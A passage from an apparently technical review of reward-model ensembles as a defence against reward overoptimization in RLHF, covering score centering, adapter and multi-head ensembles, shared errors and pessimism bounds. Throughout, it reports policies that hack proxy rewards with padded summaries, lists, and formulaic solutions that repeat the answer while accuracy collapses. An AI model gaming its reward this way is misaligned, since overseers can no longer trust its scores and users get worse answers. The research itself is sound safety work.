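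They suggest setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty so that developers don't have to tune λ. This seems impractical for the settings that have worked in experiments. The main experiment described below used a KL penalty of 0.01, which would imply λ = 50 and give answer B a score of about −198, whereas the experiment used λ values of 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that β and the strength of the KL penalty need not be equal, and did not test the suggestion by training a policy.

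*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that no aggregation rule, including the mean, is uniquely correct, because each is sensitive to different combinations of the ensemble members' errors.

### Why the scores need a common zero

Bradley-Terry training determines each model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so ensemble members can end up with different constants. These differences affect every rule except the mean, which they shift by the same amount for every answer to the prompt.

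If the third member's scores were all 10 points higher, it would give A 12.1 and B 9.0 instead of 2.1 and −1.0. It would still score A 3.1 points above B and fit the preference data equally well. But the ensemble minimum would now be 1.9 for A and 3.8 for B, so B would win. B would also win under the variance penalty, with 2.99 to A's −4.20, because A's scores would now have the larger spread.

Eisenstein and colleagues therefore call the minimum and median meaningless unless the members share a zero. They add a term in training that keeps scores near zero, which gives the members roughly the same zero. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't have this problem. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, describes centering as a crucial step that researchers often overlook. Without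 centering, a large standard deviation may reflect only differences in the members' zeros.

### The first systematic test

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimization, using Gao and colleagues' synthetic method with openly available models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

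The preference data covered 46,000 prompts. Some experiments reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds, which determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. This is a finetune ensemble, whose members share one pretrained base, whereas the members of a pretrain ensemble have separately pretrained bases.

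The researchers compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty with the average result of optimizing against each ensemble member alone. They ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, and reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps.

In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it (70% in the abstract). Gold reward did not decline with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the mean when labels were noisy.

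These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but adding 1 to every score makes the same rise a gain of 21%. Win rates don't depend on the zero point. In the same best-of-n test with noisy labels, the ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than a single model's in about 58% of comparisons, whichever rule the researchers used.

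The table gives win rates against single reward models for the smallest and largest proxies, with 25% label noise.

| Proxy parameters | Optimization method | Mean | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

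Ensembles helped even with the largest proxy reward models, which were almost as big as the policy. Policies trained against these proxies improved more slowly, so the researchers trained them for 6,000 steps. In best-of-n sampling, most of the benefit came from having several models, and the disagreement penalty added little. The penalty mattered more in reinforcement learning, where averaging the rewards of the smallest proxies was hardly better than using a single model.

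In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and its final gold reward was considerably lower. Combining an ensemble with the small KL penalty also worked with 35% label noise and in runs of 10,000 steps.

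Four-member ensembles did noticeably better than three-member ones, but adding a fifth member usually helped little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well.

A developer could not have matched these results by picking the best single model in advance. The five members had similar losses on held-out pairs. Coste and colleagues single out only one as not overoptimizing in best-of-n sampling, and it had the highest loss. Other members overoptimized despite their lower losses.

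In the sample answers, a policy trained against a single reward model correctly named the airport closest to Seattle, then repeated in slightly different words that it was a major hub. The policy trained against an ensemble with a variance penalty avoided the repetition but put the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

The researchers simulated label noise by reversing labels at random, which may also have made the task easier than it is with real people. Errors that many labelers share can lead all five ensemble members to learn the same wrong preference.

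In later work with human labels, Eisenstein and colleagues found less reason to prefer the cautious rules. The differences between rules were small, but the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. Cautious rules did slightly better for smaller reward models on the Reddit summaries.

### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five full reward models needs five times the memory of a single model and five times the computation to score each answer. Researchers have tried to reduce both by having the members share most of their parameters.

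One approach to building an ensemble uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. If a weight matrix has d rows and d columns, the correction is the product of a d × r matrix B and an r × d matrix A, with r much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, the correction has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Each ensemble member has its own set of corrections, called an adapter, and all members share the frozen weights.

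Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five-member ensembles this way in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the base and trained only 1.25% as many parameters as it contains. This saves memory and training compute, but scoring an answer still takes a separate calculation for each member, because the adapters change the computation inside the network.

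Ordinary adapters were too similar for their disagreement to be useful, so the training objective includes a term that rewards diversity. To calculate it, stack the members' A matrices and divide the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) by its overall size. The nuclear norm is larger when the rows point in different directions. For example, two identical rows of length 1 have singular values of 1.41 and 0, which sum to 1.41, while two perpendicular rows of length 1 have singular values of 1 and 1, which sum to 2. The stack's overall size is 1.41 in both cases, so the term is 1 for identical rows and 1.41 for perpendicular ones. Calculating the term slows training.

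The researchers then subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward. On the Reddit summaries, optimizing the mean alone still led to substantial overoptimization, even with the diverse adapters, but adding the penalty eliminated it. The gold model in this test had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies were based on a 350-million-parameter model. In a second test, on answering questions, the gold model had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the proxy's 7 billion, so its scores are a weaker standard.

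Ensemble members built with adapters can share a base model and differ only by small corrections to it. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may discourage good answers just because they are somewhat unusual.

The members of a multi-head ensemble share even more of the model. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gave one reward model three output layers, or heads, each of which turns the same internal representation of an answer into a score, and used the lowest score as the reward. The large base model runs only once per answer, and each head adds only one parameter for every feature the base computes.

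A reward model with three heads reached about the same gold reward as an ensemble of three full reward models, averaged over three runs. The proxies and the policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. The multi-head model needed one pass through the training data, while each full model needed three. The researchers said they chose three members because earlier work had found no benefit from four or five. That contradicts Coste and colleagues, who reported a noticeable gain from adding a fourth. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether three heads can replace a larger ensemble.

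The heads can't disagree about anything the base doesn't represent. If the base represents a true statement and a plausible false one identically, each head gives the two the same score. *RewardUQ* uses slightly larger heads and keeps them diverse with a training term that pulls each head toward its own random starting values. Where the preference data determine the scores, the data outweigh this pull and the heads agree. Elsewhere, some of their initial differences remain and can signal unfamiliar answers.

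Weight averaging merges the ensemble's members into a single model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from one pretrained base and averaged their parameters. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one reward model, though the developer still has to train all of the members. Averaging the parameters of neural networks usually produces a model that performs badly, but it can work when the networks started from the same pretrained weights. They found that the averaged model predicted preferences at least as accurately as the original models did on average.

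Weight averaging limits how diverse the reward models can be because they must share pretraining, so a developer can't use it on a pretrain ensemble. Ramé and colleagues instead varied settings such as the learning rate and data order, and started the reward models from different points along a single supervised training run. The models need to differ enough for averaging to help, but not so much that the averaged model fails.

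If a reward model's scores depend linearly on its parameters, averaging the parameters of several models gives the same result as averaging their scores, so any difference between the two methods must come from the nonlinear parts of the network. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging parameters helps when some training labels are wrong, because each training run memorizes the wrong labels in its own way and the averaged model keeps mainly what the runs have in common. They find that averaging scores retains the memorized errors.

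On summarization, a policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model, according to the paper's automated judge. Averaging more models raised the reward from a separate control model and delayed its decline, but did not prevent it. The averaged model returns only one score, so the developer can no longer use disagreement between models to penalize or look for uncertain answers during training.

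### Later tests with larger models

Coste and colleagues left replication with larger models and other data to future work. The later results support the claim that ensembles reduce overoptimization, but not the claim that they nearly eliminate it.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared methods for reducing overoptimization in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The methods included four-member ensembles that scored answers by the minimum of the members' rewards or with a variance penalty. Most of the established methods still overoptimized, and the researchers attribute the ensembles' failures to answers that all members overrate.

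Their proxy was much less reliable on unfamiliar text. They trained a model to predict which words, or parts of words, could come next in the preference data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when answers contained only continuations this model predicted, but on only 58.1%, not far above guessing, when answers contained others. Their own method penalizes these unfamiliar continuations directly and achieved the highest gold reward.

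The comparison may understate how well ensembles work. The paper lists the KL penalty as a separate method, so the ensemble runs may have lacked the small penalty that Coste and colleagues needed. Researchers who propose a new method also have less reason to tune competing methods.

Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, copied parts of a 1.1-billion-parameter model into eight "experts", trained them together and then merged them into a reward model of the original size. Using a 13-billion-parameter gold model, they compared the merged model with weight averaging and with four-member ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. The merged model generally achieved higher gold rewards than all of these when four or six experts had been active for each token during training. With two active experts, its gold-reward curve crossed that of the mean ensemble.

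Gold reward under the merged model still declined after its peak. The test also favors any method whose errors the gold model shares, because Fu and Xue trained the gold model on the same preference data as the proxies. In separate accuracy tests, a single reward model of this size correctly predicted 44.6% of human choices about helpfulness, which is worse than guessing. The mean of four such models predicted 55.0%, and the merged model with six active experts predicted 57.6%. Improvement over such a weak model is little evidence of how much an ensemble would improve on a good one.

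*RewardUQ* extends the comparison to much larger models, with bases of up to 32 billion parameters for multi-head ensembles and up to 4 billion for adapters. No method was consistently best, and the choice of base model mattered more than the type of ensemble. Multi-head ensembles benefited especially from a base already trained as a reward model. But the study evaluated predictions on fixed pairs of answers and trained no policies, so it doesn't show whether ensembles of that size prevent overoptimization.

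## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

Averaging several reward models helps if their errors cancel. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They show that a policy optimized against a proxy, under a KL penalty, earns less gold reward than one optimized against the gold reward by at most a constant times the proxy's typical error on the initial policy's answers. They also assume that the reward models are independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs, and that for every answer the average score over that distribution equals the gold reward. Under these assumptions, the typical error of the mean of n models shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the limit on the shortfall. With 100 models, the limit is a tenth of what it is with one.

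Training runs that differ only in their random seed are independent draws, but their average need not equal the gold reward. If the base model and the preference data lead most runs to the same mistake, the average will contain it too, no matter how many runs are added. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic errors of this kind to future work.

### Shared and individual errors

Suppose a member's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus two errors. One error, c, is the same for every member. The other, u, belongs to that member alone and is independent of c and of the other members' errors. Both average zero over the policy's answers. If the reward is the mean score of k members, then

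variance of the reward's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one answer. The shared error adds the same amount to every score, so it moves the mean by that amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

The table shows what happens when both variances are 0.5.

| Members | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
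|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Infinitely many | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Five members remove 40% of a single model's error variance, and adding more can remove at most another 10 percentage points. If the errors were independent, five members would leave a variance of only 0.20. If the shared variance were 5 instead of 0.5, five members would leave 5.1, but the disagreement column would be the same.

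The cautious combination rules don't help when all members share an error. In the previous section, the five members gave answer A scores of 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0. Suppose answer D is fluent but misses the question, so its true quality is 0, and the members give it 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 3.9 |
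| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.998 | 3.998 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.94 | 3.94 |

Every rule picks D. D's scores have the same variance as A's, so D stays 2.0 points ahead of A however large the penalty weight λ is. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example in which all their reward models gave a positive rating to a wordy reply that did not respond to the user.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that a developer cannot identify the shared error from the members' scores alone. The proof adds any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero to each answer's true quality, then subtracts h from every member's error. Because each score is the sum of the two, the scores stay the same while the answers' true quality changes. Scores near 4 could therefore come from a good answer that all members judge correctly or from a bad one that they all overrate.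 To tell these apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as human ratings or known answers, or further assumptions about the errors.

### What separate pretraining changes

Reward models can share errors because they learned from the same preference data or started from the same pretrained base. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the base but kept the preference data the same. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Versions of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. They finetuned each version five times for each task, which produced 25 reward models of each size per task.

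The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. On held-out data, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit pairs, 69.2% on the assistant replies and 91.3% on factual consistency, and accuracy varied little between models.

The models differed more once the researchers used them to select answers. Given the same 64 Reddit summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models with a shared base picked the same summary 43% of the time, and two with separate bases only 26%. The summary a model picked as the best of 64 scored 2.21 points higher than an ordinary one on that model, 1.96 points higher on models with the same base, and 1.68 points higher on models with other bases. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one model or its base. The remaining three quarters could be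 real quality, errors common to all the models, or a mixture, and we cannot tell which from the scores.

The next table gives the share of prompts on which the selected answer scored higher than the initial policy's answer under a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble averaged its five members' scores.

| Task | Parameters per reward model | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
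| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

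The order is the same in every row. With the largest models on Reddit summaries, using the pretrain ensemble instead of a single model cut losses by about a third, from 14.7% to 10.0%. PaLM 2, the judge not trained on these preference data, also rated single models significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Its ratings of the two kinds of ensemble differed significantly only on the summaries.

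Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and caused overoptimization even with pretrain ensembles. With the 220-million-parameter models on Reddit summaries, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the gold reward from about −0.4 to −1.78 for a single model, −1.31 for a finetune ensemble and −0.82 for a pretrain ensemble. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the weaker penalty caused no such drop, and the two kinds of ensemble reached almost the same gold reward, 2.36 and 2.37, compared with 1.73 for a single model. On the factuality task, ensembles helped only slightly and separate pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the models there rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

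The researchers then looked for ways in which the trained policies' answers had become unlike both the initial policy's answers and the preference data. They found five, none of which a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models prevented:

- On assistant replies, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, for preferred and rejected replies alike.
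- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary had in common with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries contained fewer numbers, and so less specific information.

In the Reddit data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more. Optimization turned these weak preferences into large changes. The lists are harder to explain, because labelers had no overall preference for them. Any preference for lists that the reward models shared must have come from something subtler in the data or from similarities between the separately pretrained base models, such as their architecture and the source of their training text.

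Nobody asked people whether the longer summaries or the lists were worse, and some readers may prefer them. The test combined the members' scores only by taking their mean. Policies trained against individual members reached 50% lists for three of the five members. The other two may have valued lists less, so a more cautious rule for combining scores might have limited lists. For length, however, policies trained against every member showed the same trend.

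Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to how ensembles represent uncertainty. Members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training change how an answer is rated. Far from the training data, they may all extrapolate in the same direction and give similar scores, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is low. Optimization moves the policy toward high scores, and so away from the boundary where members disagree.

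### The weak link between disagreement and error

If ensemble members share much of their error, their disagreement should be a poor guide to which scores are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found that disagreement was only weakly related to error. They wanted to reduce labeling by asking people only about the comparisons on which a reward model was most uncertain. They used a finetune ensemble and trained each member on its own random half of the comparisons, counting each included comparison twice, to make the members more different.

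Across 4,096 labels for Reddit summaries, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did not produce a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing them at random. Two other selection methods also gave no significant improvement.

Gleave and Irving replaced the human labelers with a reward model trained on all the human data. This model chose between two summaries with known probabilities, so they knew exactly how much of the uncertainty was aleatoric. For each pair, they compared the ensemble's disagreement with its error, measured as the KL divergence between its predicted probabilities and the true ones. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and reached its highest value with 42, at 0.36, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance.

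Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, but they did not test this with separately pretrained members. Low correlations can also have other causes. Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would not track error exactly, because a model that is very unsure about a pair may still be right. Small ensembles also measure disagreement imprecisely. For normally distributed scores, the typical error of the variance estimate is 100% with 3 members and 22% with 42. Yet increasing the ensemble from 3 to 42 members raised the correlation by only 0.11. Gleave and Irving thought that thousands of members might be enough, but this seems optimistic if imprecision was only a small part of the problem.

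The later experiment with separately pretrained T5 models supports part of the hypothesis. Reward models with a shared base agreed more with each other, and ensembles with separate bases selected better answers. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure how closely disagreement followed error in either kind, so nobody knows whether separate pretraining would have raised the 0.36. The five surviving hacks show that a shared base is not the only source of shared error.

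### How much selection can exploit

A shared error with a small variance can still do great harm, because optimization looks for the answers on which it is largest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* puts a limit on this for best-of-n sampling. Let v be the error variance of the ensemble's mean score for one prompt. If the members' errors are jointly sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, then the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

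√(2v log n)

plus any constant by which the ensemble misjudges all answers to that prompt. Strictly, v is a parameter that controls the tails and can be larger than the variance. For normally distributed errors the two are equal.

The limit on lost quality follows in three steps.

1. The ensemble selects answer S, although answer T has the highest true quality. S must have at least as high a score, so quality(S) + error(S) ≥ quality(T) + error(T).
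2. Rearranging gives quality(T) − quality(S) ≤ error(S) − error(T). The lost quality is therefore no more than the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the n answers.
3. The largest error averages at most √(2v log n), and the smallest at least the negative of this. The expected loss is at most 2√(2v log n).

Constant misjudgments cancel in the second step, because they don't affect which answer wins.

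With n = 1,000 and an error variance of 1 for each model, a single model's score for the selected answer can exceed the answer's quality by up to 3.7 points on average. An ensemble of five models with fully independent errors lowers this limit to 1.7. If the models share half of their error variance, the limit is 2.9 for five models and 2.6 for infinitely many.

These are upper limits on the damage, and the actual damage may be much smaller. The condition on the tails excludes the rare extreme errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, and a developer can't verify it from variances alone. A second version of the theorem allows each new answer to depend on the scores of earlier ones, but only if the errors stay within the same limits given everything that came before. Reinforcement learning can break this condition because the policy learns which errors raise its reward, so the theorem doesn't cover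 reinforcement learning in general.

Measuring the shared error requires a standard of quality, and an imperfect standard distorts the result. If the standard has independent noise, subtracting the standard from every member's score adds the same noise to all their apparent errors, which looks exactly like a shared error. If the true shared error has a variance of 0.6 and the noise has a variance of 0.3, a researcher would measure 0.9. Using two standards with independent noise can correct this. Each standard gives its own set of apparent errors, and the noise cancels when the researcher calculates the covariance between the two sets.

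A gold reward model that shares the ensemble members' common error distorts the result in the opposite direction. Subtracting its score removes that error, so in the five-member example, the researcher would measure 0.1 instead of 0.6 and conclude that the ensemble was almost six times better than it is.

The paper's tests on real reward models were small. An ensemble of four models from three families had about the same error variance as an ensemble of 1.5 independent models, with errors measured against a fifth model from the Llama family. Using four models instead of one to select from 32 answers reduced the average excess of score over quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one policy and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. Lost quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45 respectively. The researchers tested only one set of four models, so the result may depend on the choice of models.

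A second test used school-level math problems, with known answers as the measure of quality. An ensemble of five reward models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other rule for combining the models' scores did significantly better or worse than averaging them. Only 3% of the policy's attempts were correct, which left little room for any selection method to succeed.

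### Evaluators from different model families

Mixing models from different developers should give more diversity than changing a random seed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine prompted language models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

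Kohli calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the result is 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, the number could not exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. In the earlier example where half of the error variance is shared, ρ is 0.5, so five members count as 1.7 and infinitely many as 2.

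When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Some of the errors were on sentences that people also disagreed about, but the panel had only 2.7 effective votes even where at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label. It had 2.0 on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of reward models.

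Errors were almost as correlated between judges from different families as between judges from the same family, with average correlations of 0.39 and 0.44. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.9.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. Some of this agreement could come from questions with incorrect answer keys, where good models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Still, the results give no reason to expect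 better models to make more independent errors.

Neither study optimized a policy against the models. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, did so on math word problems with known answers. Their policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, wrote a solution, and an evaluator answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigned to "Yes". The reward did not use the known answers.

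At first this worked almost as well as training on the known answers. With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The policy began writing formulaic solutions that repeated the final answer many times and described it as the only logical conclusion.

Rentschler and Roberts then added evaluators from three other families, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo, and used the average of the four logarithms as the reward. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because most of the evaluators gave high scores to the same kinds of empty reasoning.

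Averaging the logarithms of probabilities is more cautious than averaging the probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.16. A very low probability from one evaluator would have kept the reward low, so the policy must have found solutions that no evaluator scored that low.

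The result doesn't apply directly to ensembles of trained reward models. If labelers reject empty claims of certainty, a trained reward model can learn to give such claims low scores. These evaluators had no such training, and they judged one solution at a time by answering a yes-or-no question. Rentschler and Roberts compare the failure to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content. Such a bias would come from how the researchers phrased the question, so it would affect all four evaluators regardless of model family.

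One evaluator was also the policy, so it changed during training. The objective had no KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues needed one even with their ensembles. The experiment is strong evidence that using several model families doesn't guarantee independent errors, but it gives little indication of how soon an ensemble of trained reward models would fail.

### What a partial reduction is worth

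Supporters of ensembles can still recommend them despite these shared errors, because removing even a third of the losses is useful and an ensemble can need little extra storage or training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten output layers on one frozen 2-billion-parameter base. It has 20,480 trainable parameters in total and needs 9.3 GB of storage, while ten separate reward models would need about 90 GB.

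Ensembles need fewer computing resources when their members share a pretrained model, but Gleave and Irving suspected that this sharing makes members too similar. Fu and Xue mention earlier work in which members with their own low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their output layers. The ensembles that need the fewest resources are therefore likely to reduce shared error the least.

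The other reply is that developers can make ensembles more diverse. *BaseReward* (2025) combined reward models built on two different base models that handle both images and text. Adding a third model, trained only on text, raised average accuracy on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%. That model's specialization in text may explain part of the gain, and the test did not involve optimizing a policy. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between the nine judges' errors would raise their effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5, but no one has shown how to do that.

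A fairer test of an ensemble is to compare it with a single, larger reward model of similar total size. Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Even with separate pretraining, an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models (1.1 billion in total) had a win rate of 72.1% on Reddit summaries, while a single 770-million-parameter model reached 79.2%. On assistant replies, the ensemble reached 75.2% and the single model 75.9%. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models nearly matched a single 3-billion-parameter model on summaries, with 85.0% to 85.3%, and beat it on replies, with 79.2% to 77.9%. A single larger reward model is therefore often at least as good a use of the same computing power, although it gives the developer no disagreement to monitor.

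Ensembles make the most sense when a larger base model isn't available or when the members already exist. The first few members provide most of the benefit. After that, outside evidence about the policy's answers probably helps more than another model trained on the same labels. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, three additional evaluators did not prevent the collapse, but showing a single evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the training problems largely prevented it, with a slight loss of accuracy late in training.

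## Other uncertainty estimates and how accurate they are

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by comparing several reward models. Other methods need only one, sometimes with a small addition. Some of these methods measure aleatoric uncertainty, which gives little reason to distrust a high score.

### Contested answers and unfamiliar answers

In one comparison, many raters have seen similar pairs and split evenly, perhaps because half of them prefer a formal tone. Another, from the length example, is between a 400-word answer and a 150-word one. The three reward models that all fit the preference data predict a 99.3%, 50% and 0.7% chance that the longer answer wins.

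The average prediction is 50% in both cases. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the next label is also the same, 0.25. *RewardUQ* gives a standard formula for splitting this variance:

variance of the label = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that one model predicts. The first term is epistemic uncertainty and the second is aleatoric. For the evenly split pair, every model predicts 50%, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. For the 400-word answer, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part 0.09. Only the 0.16 would shrink with more labels.

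Some methods treat a small gap between two scores as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose a developer has only the reward model that gives 0.02 points per word, and penalizes answers whose predicted chance of beating a reference answer is near 50%. The formal answer loses reward even though its score is correct, while the 400-word answer loses almost none because its predicted chance is 99.3%. The policy learns to avoid answers that people disagree about, and it still has an incentive to make its answers longer than necessary.

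*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards for both kinds of uncertainty, which it measures by an ensemble's disagreement and the variance of annotators' ratings. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. However, it assumes that the two uncertainties bound the reward's error, and Singha used simulated annotators and did not test language models.

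### Models that output a mean and a variance

The Bradley-Terry model treats an answer's reward as a fixed number and attributes disagreement between raters to chance. A mean-variance model instead assumes that the reward varies, and outputs its mean and variance for each answer. Higher variance moves the predicted probability that one answer beats another toward 50%. If two answers' mean rewards differ by 2, the higher-scoring one has an 88% chance of winning when there is no variance, but only about 73% when their variances add up to 8.

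A difference of 1 without noise also gives 73%, so the labels for that pair alone aren't enough to distinguish a small difference from a larger, noisy one. The model has to learn which it is from how similar answers compare with many others.

The variance output of a mean-variance model adds almost no computation. It can identify contested answers, because training raises the variance where similar answers received conflicting labels. But for a 400-word answer outside the range of the training data, the model extrapolates the variance just as it does the score, and nothing in training makes that variance large. *RewardUQ* classifies this variance as aleatoric and leaves mean-variance models out of its comparison.

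### Why optimizing a lower bound can be safe

A developer who can estimate epistemic uncertainty can optimize the lowest plausible reward instead of the predicted one, which researchers call pessimism. Suppose the proxy's score for each answer is within u of that answer's true quality, where u can differ between answers. The developer picks answer S, which has the highest score minus u, although answer T has the highest true quality.

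1. The true quality of S is at least its lower bound.
2. The lower bound of S is at least that of T, or the developer would have picked T.
3. The lower bound of T is at most 2u(T) below T's true quality.

The developer therefore loses at most 2u(T), twice the uncertainty about the best answer, regardless of the uncertainty about the other answers. Picking the answer with the highest score, S, only limits the loss to u(S) + u(T), and S may well be the answer with the largest error.

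In the length example, the developer might estimate the 150-word answer's quality at 3.0 ± 0.2 and the 400-word answer's at 8.0 ± 10. The lower bounds are 2.8 and −2.0, so a developer who goes by the lower bound picks the shorter answer. If the 400-word answer were better, the developer would not find out. A lower bound is more cautious than the posterior mean, which protects the developer only on average.

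Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their method finds all the weights that are reasonably compatible with the labels, and rates each policy by its lowest average reward under any of them. With d features and n comparisons, the policy falls short of the best one by at most roughly

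constant × √(d/n) × coverage term

The coverage term is large when the best policy's answers have features that rarely differed between the two answers in a labeled pair. The constant grows quickly with how large the rewards can be, because when one answer is almost certain to be preferred, the comparison reveals little about how much better it is.

Without pessimism, more data may not help. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which ordinary training loses at least 0.1 points on average for any number of comparisons n, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In a simpler example of how ordinary training can fail, A beats B in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and C appears only once and happens to beat A. The score that makes C's single win most probable is infinitely high, so a policy that maximizes the score always gives C, even after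 another million comparisons of A and B.

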